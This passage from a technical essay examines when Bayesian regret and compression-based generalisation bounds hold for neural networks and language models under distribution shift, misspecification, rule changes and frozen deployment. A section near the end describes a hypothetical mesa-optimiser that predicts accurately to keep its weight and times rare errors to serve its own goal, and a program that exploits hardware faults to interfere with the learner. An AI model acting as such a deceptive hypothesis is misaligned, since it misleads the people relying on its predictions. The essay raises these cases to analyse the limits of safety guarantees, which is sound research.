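For thresholds, with T = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.01, this is about 4,300 more mistakes than the best threshold makes. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that an adversary who adapts to the past can do little more harm than i.i.d. sampling, which settled a question open since the 2011 work. In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) also consider labels that are smoothed along with the inputs, but they regard that assumption as much stronger than they would like.

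The logarithm matters because σ can be tiny. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values, the base distribution is uniform, and the deployment images use only the darker half of each pixel's range. Then σ is at most 2^(−1,000), but at that value log(1/σ) is only about 693. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) explains that the methods with this logarithmic dependence are computationally inefficient. The efficient methods, which use an ordinary training procedure as a subroutine, have regret that grows with a power of 1/σ, and in general no method of that kind can avoid this growth.

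Anyone using such a bound still has to choose a base distribution and a σ for which the condition will hold in deployment. If the base is the training distribution, the condition limits the density ratio between deployment and training, which is how much more probable any input can become. Bounds for frozen networks use the same ratio. If web-footed birds in woods had probability zero in training but appear in deployment, no σ satisfies the condition.

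Steve Hanneke's 2021 paper *Learning Whenever Learning Is Possible* examines more generally which processes for producing inputs allow a learner's average error to fall to zero, whatever the labelling rule. For learners that keep updating, he proves that this is possible only if, however the possible inputs are divided into separate regions (perhaps infinitely many), the number of regions visited grows more slowly than the number of inputs. Otherwise new regions keep turning up at a steady rate, and old labels don't help there because the rule may do anything in them. I.i.d. inputs always meet the condition, but the bisecting scores for the threshold 1/3 fail it because every score is new and could have its own region. The condition concerns only the long-run average, so it gives no number to compare with the 29 bits above.

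### Ten billion bits

Suppose a network has a billion weights, and its predictions stay within ε only if each weight falls in one particular 1/1,024 of its range. Each weight then adds 10 bits to C, for a total of 10 billion bits. A learner that assigned probability one half to every label would lose one bit per label, so the bound is no better than guessing until 10 billion labels have arrived.

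If the total excess is at most ten billion bits, the average over a trillion labels is at most 0.01 bits per label. That would be excellent if the inputs kept coming from one source, but it is much less reassuring if they shift, because most of the ten billion bits could still come after the shift. A deployment of a million labels could end long before the learner caught up.

Ten bits per weight may be far too pessimistic, since much of a real network is redundant. The best evidence on how far large networks can be compressed comes from related work that uses compression to prove that language models will do nearly as well on new text as on their training text. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers call a bound on its loss non-vacuous if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing among all tokens with equal probability.

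Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first such bounds. They used a standard inequality for a model h and m independent samples, with logarithms in nats:

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here Δ is the range of the loss, δ is the probability that the inequality fails, and the prior P(h) is roughly 2 to the power of minus the model's compressed size in bits. Log loss has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. To keep the compressed size small, they trained only 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, which a fixed random projection converts into changes to the 124 million weights of GPT-2 small. They then rounded the numbers to 11 or 17 levels. The largest setting takes at most about 820,000 bits, plus small overheads.

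The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. But the compression had badly damaged the model, which often produced ungrammatical text and scored 10.53 bits on held-out data. A normally trained version scored 4.35, yet its best bound was 70.76, far worse than guessing.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Those bounds treat whole documents as the independent samples, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead use the tokens, which far outnumber the documents. They compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. These differences average out even for dependent tokens, so m can be the number of tokens.

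With 1.2 trillion tokens, the model no longer has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. LLaMA2-7B has 7 billion weights, which take about 14 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, and its guarantee is 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The 70-billion-weight version takes about 140 billion bits, and its guarantee is 6.14 in the full results. (The main text has 6.39, which appears to belong to the version tuned for chat.) The larger model predicts better but has a worse bound because it is ten times the size with the same amount of text.

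Suppose a Bayes mixture covers all compressed models, with prior weights that halve for each extra bit of compressed size. By the regret bound, its total loss on any text of 1.2 trillion tokens would exceed that of the compressed LLaMA2-7B by at most 14 billion bits, or 0.012 bits per token. Nobody could run such a mixture, whereas the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues apply to an existing network.

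Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, a model stores 3 bits per weight and trains on 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the bound guarantees that its expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. They find that the guaranteed gap shrinks as models and datasets grow together, because the loss varies less and rounding the weights raises it less.

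*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest codes so far, and it describes a network by its training instead of its weights. A sender wants to transmit a trained "student" network to a receiver, who has the untrained student and the same random seed. At each step, both generate the same numbered list of candidate texts from the student. The sender also has a better "teacher" network and uses it to pick one candidate, so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the candidate's number, and both train their copy of the student on that text.

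The number takes about as many bits as the divergence of the student from the teacher, plus a small overhead. Where the two networks already agree, it takes almost no bits, however many weights the student has and however unpredictable the text is. Transmitting the data this way could be impractically slow, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. But Qiu and colleagues only need the length of the code, which they calculate by sampling from the teacher directly.

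For models trained at the efficient ratio of text to weights, the code takes about 1 bit per weight, so a billion weights would take a billion bits instead of ten billion. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones. The resulting bounds for billion-weight models are tighter than those based on rounding weights to 4 bits, even assuming the rounding does no damage.

A bound obtained by compression holds for the compressed model and not necessarily for the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. The guarantee for LLaMA2 covers the 2-bit version, and the guarantee for requential coding covers the student.

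### The sampling assumptions that remain

None of these bounds covers a shift to new inputs. The 2023 bound assumes that documents are sampled independently from one source. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also assumes i.i.d. samples, although it measures complexity by the number of ways to choose a limited set of concepts from a larger pool rather than by the size of the weights.

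The token-level bounds allow dependence, but they limit a narrower quantity, which is the model's expected loss if we kept every context in the training data and drew its next token again. Lotfi and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't extend to different contexts. They argue that predicting the redrawn tokens still requires real generalisation, because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They also find a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of this quantity and the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. That is encouraging, but it comes from a few models on familiar kinds of text. In the bird example, redrawing the label of each training photograph wouldn't test how the model handles a web-footed bird in a wood.

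PAC-Bayesian bounds for time series relax independence in another way. *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Dynamical Systems Including Stable RNNs* (Eringis, Leth and colleagues, 2023) proves one for recurrent networks trained on a single series, such as years of readings from one machine. The gap between training loss and long-run loss, which is the limit of the expected loss as time goes on, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This limit must exist, and the data must be bounded and only weakly dependent, so that distant readings have little to do with each other. The network must also be stable, meaning that the effect of its starting state dies away exponentially. The theorem does not cover a machine that someone later moves to another factory.

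### Has anyone measured C?

Bushnaq gave no value of C for any real network, and in September 2025 he listed estimating it as an open problem. The compressed sizes above can't replace an estimate of C because they depend on average loss, as do the compression results for the Pythia models, and because they correspond to priors that favour compressible networks instead of a uniform prior over weights.

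As with the compressed LLaMA2, the length of a student network's code limits a mixture's regret against that student on both familiar and shifted inputs, but it doesn't indicate how well the student itself would predict the shifted inputs.

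## What if no hypothesis is true, or the labelling rule changes?

The regret bound still holds when the true labelling rule μ is not among the hypotheses, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the hypothesis with the lowest total loss over the sequence. That hypothesis may predict badly on the inputs that matter most.

### A lead of 20,000 bits

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses, A and B, each with prior weight 1/2. On training inputs, A's average loss is 0.10 bits per label and B's is 0.12. On deployment inputs, A's is 3 bits and B's is 0.2. A could be a shortcut like the background rule, which predicts slightly better than B on familiar photographs and far worse on others.

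After 1,000,000 training inputs, A has lost 100,000 bits and B 120,000, so B's weight is about 2^(−20,000) and the mixture predicts as A does. In deployment, B loses 2.8 fewer bits than A on each label, so its weight reaches A's after 20,000/2.8, or about 7,143, labelled inputs. Until then the mixture loses about 3 bits per label, while assigning probability one half to each of the two labels would lose only 1. The mixture's total loss over those inputs is about 21,400 bits, compared with about 1,400 for B alone.

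The bound holds throughout, so the learner's total loss is never more than one bit above either hypothesis's. The learner finished training 20,000 bits ahead of B, so it can lose that entire lead in deployment before its total loss exceeds B's. If deployment ends after 5,000 labels, the learner follows A to the end.

More training makes the delay longer. After ten million training inputs, B would need about 71,000 deployment labels. A better prior hardly helps, since giving B a billion times A's initial weight removes only 30 bits of the lead, or 11 labels. Likewise, Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, for models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a wrong model.

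None of this could happen if A or B were true. For two labels, a true rule never has an expected loss above 1 bit, which excludes A. If B were true, A would get K or more bits ahead of it with probability at most 2^(−K), by Markov's inequality, so a lead of 20,000 bits excludes B just as firmly.

### Closest on which inputs?

When every hypothesis is wrong, the posterior usually concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the source of the data. Jewson reviews theorems that show this under some regularity conditions. The divergence is an average over the inputs that occur, so one hypothesis can be closest on the training inputs and another on the deployment inputs. A true rule has zero divergence on every input, so it stays closest however the inputs shift.

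Hutter describes two cases in which the learner's total divergence from μ stays bounded even though μ is not a hypothesis. In the first, some hypothesis stays so close to μ that its total divergence over the whole sequence is finite, which adds only a constant to the bound. In the second, one hypothesis is chosen at random at the start and used for the whole sequence. For example, the total stays bounded if a single coin toss decides whether the feet rule or the background rule labels all the photographs. But with a new toss for each photograph, the labels follow a blend that matches none of the three hypotheses, and the total can grow without limit.

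There is still a reason to use Bayes' rule when no hypothesis is true. Jewson credits Bissiri and colleagues with the clearest version of the argument, which is essentially that the posterior minimises the general regret bound over all distributions Q on the hypotheses. But the posterior weights only compare the hypotheses with each other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a coin is fair, but one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Each toss shifts the log ratio of their weights by two bits, up or down. After 10,000 tosses, there is nearly one chance in three that one hypothesis has a weight below 2^(−200), although both are equally wrong.

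Gelman and Shalizi conclude that statisticians have to check a fitted model against the data, because posterior probabilities over candidate models can't reveal what is wrong with all of them. In their own work on American elections, their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. They saw from graphs of the fitted curves that this was wrong, and let the effect vary by state without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. With the new model, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

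Such a check would quickly produce strong evidence against A. After eight deployment labels, B is 22 bits ahead on those labels alone, and a lead that large would have a probability of less than one in five million if A were true. Yet the learner's weights still favour A by more than 19,900 bits.

### Fewer bits, more mistakes

The failures so far came from a shift in the inputs. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) showed that a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false can also fail on i.i.d. data, however much data it sees. This result concerns classification error, the share of labels the learner guesses wrongly, not log loss.

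Grünwald and Langford start with hypotheses that are classifiers, which output a label without a probability. To apply Bayes' rule, they assume that a classifier errs at the same rate θ on every input, so the label it outputs has probability 1 − θ. They put a prior on both the classifier and θ.

One good classifier errs on 20% of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones each err on, say, 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the same 30% of inputs, the easy ones. On the other 70%, each is right or wrong as if by its own coin toss.

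In 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. A given bad classifier gets them all right with probability 2^(−7,000), so among the first 2^7,000 bad classifiers, about one should have a perfect record. If prior weights fall slowly, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, this lucky classifier's prior weight is around 2^(−7,000). That is a penalty of about 7,000 bits, but its log loss on the labels is almost zero. The good classifier starts with a large prior weight, but even with the best θ, its 2,000 mistakes bring its total log loss to about 7,219 bits. The lucky classifier therefore gets far more posterior weight, although it is no better than a coin toss on the next hard input. With more data, other classifiers become the lucky ones, and the learner's error rate stays near 35%. In the worst version of this construction, it approaches 36%, while the good classifier's error rate is 20%.

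This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because a forecaster can have lower log loss and still make more mistakes. Suppose 70% of inputs are hard, and a forecaster gives each label probability one half on those and is certain and correct on the rest. Its log loss is 0.70 bits per label, and it gets 35% of labels wrong. The good classifier, with θ = 0.2, has a higher log loss of 0.72 bits per label but gets only 20% wrong. Separating easy inputs from hard ones greatly lowers the forecaster's log loss but doesn't reduce its mistakes. A mixture of lucky classifiers behaves much like this forecaster, because the classifiers agree on the easy inputs and disagree on the hard ones.

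The regret bound does limit the mistakes, since each one costs the learner at least one bit. Grünwald and Langford use this to prove that if the best classifier errs at rate e, the learner's long-run share of mistakes is at most

H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

For e = 0.2 the limit is 72%, which is worse than random guessing. Hutter's much tighter limit on extra mistakes doesn't apply here because it requires μ to be one of the hypotheses.

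A method built for i.i.d. data does find the good classifier. It picks the classifier c with the smallest value of

training error rate + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m]

where P(c) is the prior weight of c and m is the number of examples. After 10,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores 0.49 in spite of its perfect record. The good one scores about 0.22 if its prior weight is one half. But the argument for this method relies on i.i.d. sampling, so it carries no guarantee for arbitrary sequences.

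It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The class must have infinite VC dimension, and the possible gap shrinks if the prior weights fall faster. Grünwald and Langford also concede that their proof covers only classifiers that output a bare label, while statisticians have mostly used this way of adding probabilities for classifiers with a numerical output, such as neural networks. They suspect that similar failures exist for these classifiers but did not prove it.

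### Too many easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen (journal version 2017) found a similar failure in linear regression, a far more ordinary setting, though by experiment rather than proof. The output depended on four of 50 input variables, plus noise. In half the examples, however, every input and the output were exactly zero. The hypotheses wrongly assumed the same amount of noise in every example, but one of them had all the right coefficients.

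When the noise really was the same everywhere, standard Bayesian averaging did very well. With the zeros added, it favoured models that used many irrelevant variables. Up to about 100 examples, its average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 variables than with 50. The researchers suspect that with unlimited variables it would never recover.

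The log loss was excellent throughout. The mixture's predictions were very narrow at the zero inputs, which made up half the examples, and this lowered the log loss by more than the wrong coefficients raised it on the other half. Each hypothesis has a single noise level, but their average can be narrow at some inputs and wide at others. By about the ninetieth example, the mixture's total log loss was more than 30 nats lower than that of the best single hypothesis. If the model and prior were right, a gap that large would have a probability of about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression and treat it as a sign that the model is wrong.

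### A lower learning rate

Their repair is to make the learner update less on each label. The new weights are proportional to

prior weight × (probability the hypothesis gave the labels)^η

The exponent η is the learning rate. Standard Bayes has η = 1, and with η = 0 the posterior always equals the prior. η is hard to choose, and choosing it by Bayesian methods failed in the experiments. The SafeBayes algorithm instead runs through the data in order for each candidate η. At each step it records the expected loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights. It then selects the η with the lowest total loss. A single hypothesis can't reproduce a mixture that is narrow in one place and wide in another, so a posterior that predicts well only by mixing hypotheses gets a high loss.

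In one of the experiments, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4. SafeBayes generally did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and about as well when the model was right. But Grünwald and van Ommen say that anyone who only cares about log loss should keep η at 1. Lowering η also weakens the regret bound, because the penalty becomes log₂(1/w(g))/η, so at η = 0.4 a limit of 10 bits becomes 25 bits.

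Lowering the learning rate does not help the learner with hypotheses A and B. At η = 0.4, A's lead after training is 8,000 bits instead of 20,000, but each deployment label reduces that lead by only 1.12 bits instead of 2.8, so B still needs 7,143 labels to overtake A. A lower learning rate helps against hypotheses that look good by luck, whereas A really was better on the training inputs.

Another option is to replace log loss in the update with the loss that matters for the task, such as the number of misclassified examples. Jewson describes posteriors of this kind and cites work by Jiang and Tanner in which they improved predictions from wrong models. With a fixed learning rate, this is the same update used in prediction with expert advice. The scale of the loss then has to be set separately, because doubling every loss doesn't change which hypothesis is best but makes the posterior concentrate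 on it twice as fast.

### Hypotheses that switch

The labelling rule can also change. Suppose the museum labels the ten species of bird by one of the 1,024 rules, then adopts a new definition of "water bird" and switches to another rule. No single rule now fits the whole sequence. The first label under the new definition may contradict every rule that still has any weight, which makes the learner's loss infinite. The bound still holds, but only because every comparator's loss is infinite too.

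The remedy is to add hypotheses in which the rule changes. Each has the form "use rule g up to step t, then rule h". With 2²⁰ (about a million) possible steps, there are 1,024 × 2²⁰ × 1,024 = 2⁴⁰ of these hypotheses, and if they have equal weights, the total log loss is at most 40 bits. Ten of those bits are for the first rule, as before. The switch adds 30 bits, 20 for its time and 10 for the new rule. The learner therefore makes at most 40 mistakes, however many photographs it sees and whenever the museum changes its rule.

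*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gets nearly the same result without storing a trillion hypotheses. Its fixed-share algorithm keeps one weight per rule and, after each update, moves a small fraction of each rule's weight to the others, so that no rule's weight can fall close to zero. If the fraction is one in a million, this sharing adds 1.4 bits to the bound over a million labels without a switch, and each switch adds about 30 bits.

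The same method almost removes the delay in the example of A and B. B's weight can't fall below about one in a million, so B is never more than 20 bits behind. At 2.8 bits per label, it catches up within about eight deployment labels instead of 7,143. The regret bound also now compares the learner with "A, then B" rather than with A or B alone. Over the training inputs and the first 7,143 deployment inputs, A and B each lose about 121,400 bits in total, while "A, then B" loses 101,400. The bound guarantees that the learner's total loss is within a few dozen bits of the lower figure.

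The right fraction depends on how often switches occur, which the learner may not know. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune the fraction automatically. This adds as much loss as estimating the bias of a coin, about 11 bits over a million steps, but the method needs memory that grows with the length of the sequence.

The method suits rules that stay fixed for long periods between changes. If one of 1,024 rules replaces another every ten labels, and each switch adds 30 bits to the bound, the bound allows an average loss of 3 bits per label, which is worse than guessing.

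### Switching programs in a universal prior

A universal prior already contains switching hypotheses. If g and h are programs, so is "use g up to step t, then h". Its length is roughly the lengths of g and h plus the bits needed to specify t. A round number like 1,000,000 takes few bits, but most numbers of that size take somewhat more than 20. Hutter's class contains every computable distribution over sequences, including ones that depend on the position in the sequence, so a rule that changes at a computable time counts as one fixed hypothesis and the problem is realizable again. In Bushnaq's version, the machine resets before each input, so the program can't count steps and the input would have to include the date.

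A program can also switch rules based on the input instead of the time. For example, it might use A for photographs like those in training and B for all others. If this program is 300 bits longer than A, it starts 300 bits behind and stays there throughout training, however long that lasts, because the two make identical predictions on the training photographs. In deployment, it overtakes A after about 107 labels. The delay depends on how hard it is to describe the difference between old and new inputs, not on the amount of training data.

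But the learner still needs those 107 labels. "A, then the opposite of B" is nearly as short a program as "A, then B" and fits the training data equally well, and plain A is shorter than either. Their relative weights stay the same until the first deployment label arrives, and until then the learner predicts as A does. If each label arrives 1,000 predictions late, the learner loses 3 bits on each of 1,000 predictions before its weights begin to change. If the labelling rule changes while the inputs stay the same, as with the museum's new definition, even a learner that checks for unfamiliar photographs will detect nothing unusual until the labels arrive.

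## Does the bound still hold once a network is deployed?

The regret bound does not hold for most deployed networks, because it requires the learner to see the true label after each prediction and update on it. Developers usually fix a network's weights after training and then run it on inputs that nobody labels, so it can repeat the same mistake forever. Bushnaq presents his bound as covering generalisation to new distributions, which is true for a Bayesian learner that keeps receiving labels. But people who ask about that kind of generalisation usually want to know how a network will behave once training has ended.

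### Ten bits once, or ten bits every time

The earlier learner has two deterministic rules, the true one and a shortcut, that agree on every training input. If the shortcut starts with 1,024 times the weight of the true rule, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 when training ends. A learner that keeps updating loses about 10 bits at the first disagreement and nothing afterwards. A frozen learner gives the correct label a probability of 1/1,025 at every disagreement, so it loses about 10 bits each time, and 10,001 bits over 1,000 disagreements.

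The derivation fails at the point where it multiplies the predictions together. Write v(h) for the weight of h at the end of training. For the next two labels, the predictions of a learner that updates multiply to

Σ v(h) · h(y₁|x₁) · h(y₂|x₂), summed over all hypotheses h

while those of a frozen learner multiply to

[Σ v(h) · h(y₁|x₁)] · [Σ v(h) · h(y₂|x₂)]

On two disagreements, the first expression equals 1/1,025 and the second about one in a million. The true rule's weight reduces the first product only once, however many labels arrive, but it can reduce the second once per label. All that remains for the frozen learner is a limit on each input separately:

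log loss on an input ≤ log loss of μ on that input + log₂(1/v(μ))

The bound log₂(1/v(μ)) applies to the updating learner's total extra loss over the entire future, but to the frozen learner's extra loss on each input separately. If training has raised v(μ) to 0.99, the bound is 0.0145 bits, and freezing does little harm whatever inputs arrive. In the shortcut example the bound is 10 bits, because no training input distinguished the two rules.

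### Errors still to come

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, bound the error that remains for a learner that has already seen some data and keeps updating. For any Bayes mixture that contains μ, they treat the current weights as a new prior, which limits the expected future divergence to log₂(1/v(μ)), where v(μ) is the current weight of μ. This limit would stay at 10 bits after a million more photographs on which the shortcut and the true rule agree, but would fall to zero after one on which they disagree.

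For Solomonoff's universal prior, they find a limit that depends on what the past data reveal about μ. After data x of length ℓ, the learner's future log loss exceeds that of μ by at most

K(μ|x) + K(ℓ) + constant

where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can read x. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The usual limit, K(μ), is about 6.3 million bits, because a program for the sequence has to contain the image. Once the learner has seen the image, a short program can copy it, and the limit drops to a constant.

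The K(ℓ) term can't be removed in general. If a sequence has ℓ zeros followed by ones forever, the learner loses at least K(ℓ) bits, up to a constant, at the first 1. For most lengths near a million, K(ℓ) is around 20 bits or more. The loss at a change therefore grows with the length of the uneventful past, but only slowly.

Chernov and colleagues also show that K(μ) alone doesn't limit future errors after every possible past. If a fair coin lands heads a million times in a row, the learner becomes almost certain of heads and will predict the next toss badly. The bound on expected total error still holds because a fair coin almost never produces such a run.

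In a neural network, training can even reduce the weight of the true rule relative to a shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use singular learning theory to compare two regions of weight space, one around a simple but wrong solution and one around a complex but correct one. For n i.i.d. examples, ignoring terms that grow more slowly,

ln(odds of simple over complex) ≈ n · (extra training loss of the complex one) + (extra λ of the complex one) · ln n

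where the loss is in nats per example and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose the complex solution's λ is higher by 10, but its loss is lower by 0.001 nats. The posterior then favours the simple solution until about 117,000 examples have arrived. If the two losses are equal, it favours the simple one forever, and each doubling of the data multiplies the odds by about 1,000. The mixture's loss at the first disagreement therefore grows by about 10 bits with each doubling.

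Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that performance tests can't provide enough assurance about a widely deployed system, because networks with equal scores may compute their answers differently. They acknowledge that their formula describes a Bayesian posterior, which ordinary training doesn't necessarily follow.

### What i.i.d. training still guarantees

A frozen learner can still have a useful guarantee if its training data were i.i.d. and the problem is realizable. Suppose the learner updates on n examples and saves a copy of its predictor before seeing each label. The expected divergences of these n predictors from μ add up to at most log₂(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ. Each predictor's divergence is measured on a fresh draw from the training distribution, so its expected value would be the same on any other fresh draw.

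Now freeze all n copies and predict with their average. The divergence of μ from an average of predictors is never more than the average of the separate divergences. It follows that

expected excess loss per input ≤ log₂(1/w)/n

If log₂(1/w) is 1,000 bits and n is a million, the limit is 0.001 bits per input. The guarantee also holds for one copy picked at random, but not necessarily for the last copy, because a limit on the total doesn't determine which copies were good.

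Suppose next that the inputs shift, but no input becomes more than B times as probable as it was in training. Each input then contributes at most B times as much to the average error, so

expected excess loss per input in deployment ≤ B · log₂(1/w)/n

If photographs of birds outside their usual setting made up 1% of the training data and make up half of the deployment data, with nothing else changed, then B = 50 and the limit in the example rises to 0.05 bits per input. The limit is still useful because a million training photographs would have included about 10,000 of such birds. If they had made up only one in a million training photographs, B would be 500,000 and the limit would be a useless 500 bits per input. If they could never have appeared in training, B would be infinite, as in the shortcut example.

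B can also be enormous even when each change is small. If an image has 1,000 independent pixels, and the shift can make each pixel's value 10% more probable, B can reach about 10⁴¹. For a learner that keeps updating on a realizable problem, the bound on total error contains no such factor.

### Recent results for deep networks

Statisticians have proved similar guarantees for deep networks without using a prior. Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, study networks that predict a number from d input features. If the density ratio never exceeds Γ, the average squared error in deployment is at most Γ times the average squared error on the training distribution. They show that the error of their networks shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For n independent examples, that rate is

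n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where s measures the smoothness of the true function. With s = 2 and two features, reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data. With ten features, it takes about 3,200 times as much. The theory also covers many kinds of time series, where dependence between examples can reduce the effective amount of data.

The density ratio can be unbounded. Suppose training inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, while deployment inputs have density ln(1/x), which is concentrated near zero. The ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero, but it exceeds 7 for fewer than one training input in a thousand. Kengne and Mossa Ockegna handle such cases by weighting each training example by its density ratio, capped at some maximum. This keeps the best possible rate if every power of the ratio has a finite average. If the ratio is unknown, they first train a separate network to estimate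 it.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, combine several training sets with different input distributions. They measure the value of the combined data by an effective sample size:

sum over the sources of: number of examples / [(1 + shift) × noise variance]

where "shift" is a number that limits how widely the density ratio for that source can vary. A source with a million examples, a shift of 49 and a noise variance of 1 counts as 20,000 examples. A source with 50,000 examples, no shift and the same noise counts as 50,000, so the smaller collection is worth more than twice as much. Xu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method can do better with the same data by more than a logarithmic factor.

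The theorem requires every source to cover the deployment inputs. A source with no web-footed birds in woods would break this condition, even if another source had thousands of them. The theorem also concerns the network with the lowest weighted error in its class, which training may not find. The smoothness assumption plays the same role as prior weight in the Bayesian result, but neither guarantee extends to inputs that could not occur in training.

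### Does learning from context count?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but its predictions also depend on what is in its context window, the text it can process at once. If that text contains labelled examples, the model's later predictions can improve. This counts as updating in the proof, which requires the product of successive predictions to equal a prior-weighted sum over hypotheses, whether the information about past labels is in the weights or the context. A frozen network would therefore satisfy the bound within one context if its predictions there matched those of a Bayes mixture, though real networks can match them only approximately.

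Here the prior is implicit in the network's predictions before it has seen any labels, and the network returns to that prior at the start of each new context. Suppose the 1,000 disagreements from the shortcut example are spread evenly over 100 conversations, with the correct label shown after each prediction. The model loses about 10 bits in each conversation, or 1,000 bits in total. A learner that kept its updates across conversations would lose 10 bits in total, and one that never updated would lose 10,001.

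The bound also requires the true labels to appear in the context, and a model's own earlier answers can't replace them. Suppose the learner in the shortcut example drew a label from its own mixture on an input where the shortcut and the true rule disagree, then updated on that label as though it were true. It would almost always draw the shortcut's label, which would reduce the true rule's weight to zero. Its log loss would then be infinite on the next true label where the two rules disagree.

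Telling a learner only whether its guess was right is enough when there are two labels, since a wrong guess means the other label is correct, but it can be far less informative when there are many. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one unknown symbol. If the learner sees the symbol, it should predict well almost at once. If it learns only whether each guess was right, it may have to try every possibility, which for 1,024 species of bird means up to 1,023 wrong guesses. In general, the bound on the number of errors can rise from about K(μ) to about 2^K(μ).

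People often ask a model questions because they don't know the answers, so in many conversations the model never receives a label. The bound then guarantees nothing about the model's later answers.

### Can a bound on total error exclude one serious mistake?

Even with perfect feedback, the bound limits only the total error, not when errors happen or how much harm each does. A hypothesis that matches the true rule on all but a few rare inputs can therefore have very low total loss and still cause a disaster.

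A hypothesis that fails only on rare inputs controls the prediction there only if it has more weight than the true rule. A program that consists of the true rule plus an exception is usually longer than the true rule. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the program has about a millionth of the true rule's weight under a universal prior, so the mixture gives the wrong label a probability of about one in a million. Hypotheses that are simpler than the true rule and fail only on rare inputs are more dangerous.

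A hypothesis could also be a program that pursues a goal of its own, which AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimiser. Such a program might predict accurately nearly all the time, because accurate predictions preserve its weight, and err only when that would serve its goal. The bound limits the total error over every prediction the learner will ever make, so the program can't mislead the learner indefinitely. But its average error may be very low, well within what the bound allows, and it can time its few errors carefully.

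Suppose such a program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the true rule. It gives the correct label a probability of 1/8 on chosen inputs and predicts perfectly on all others. Each chosen input divides its weight relative to the true rule by eight, so it can cause four wrong guesses before the true rule outweighs it. Any number of correct predictions can come between those wrong guesses.

The bound limits the number of errors, but that number may not be what matters. Limiting it also limits the total harm if no single error can do more than some fixed amount of harm, but not if one error can do more harm than everything else combined. The derivation also assumes that hypotheses can only output predictions. A program on a real computer might exploit a hardware fault to interfere with the rest of the learner, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

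### A learner that asks for help

A learner could avoid such errors by acting without help only when its plausible hypotheses agree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give such a method for a program that imitates a human demonstrator. They argue that separate training and deployment phases make little sense when the program's actions affect the situations it meets later, since deployment could lose all resemblance to training.

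The learner ranks models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. It considers a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to act, and it updates only on what the demonstrator does.

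In the shortcut example, the true rule's weight is 1/1,025. With α = 0.0005, the learner considers both rules. When they first disagree, the lowest probability they give each label is zero, so the learner is certain to request the label. It then receives the right label, drops the shortcut and never makes a mistake. With α = 0.01, the learner excludes the true rule from the start. Only the shortcut remains, so the learner never requests a label, never updates and errs at every disagreement, just like a frozen learner.

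The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of α. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always remains among those the learner considers, where w is the true model's prior weight. As long as it remains, the learner is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action by itself. Including the cases where the learner asks the demonstrator, the probability of any action at a given step is at most twice the demonstrator's.

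The learner also asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12)/α³

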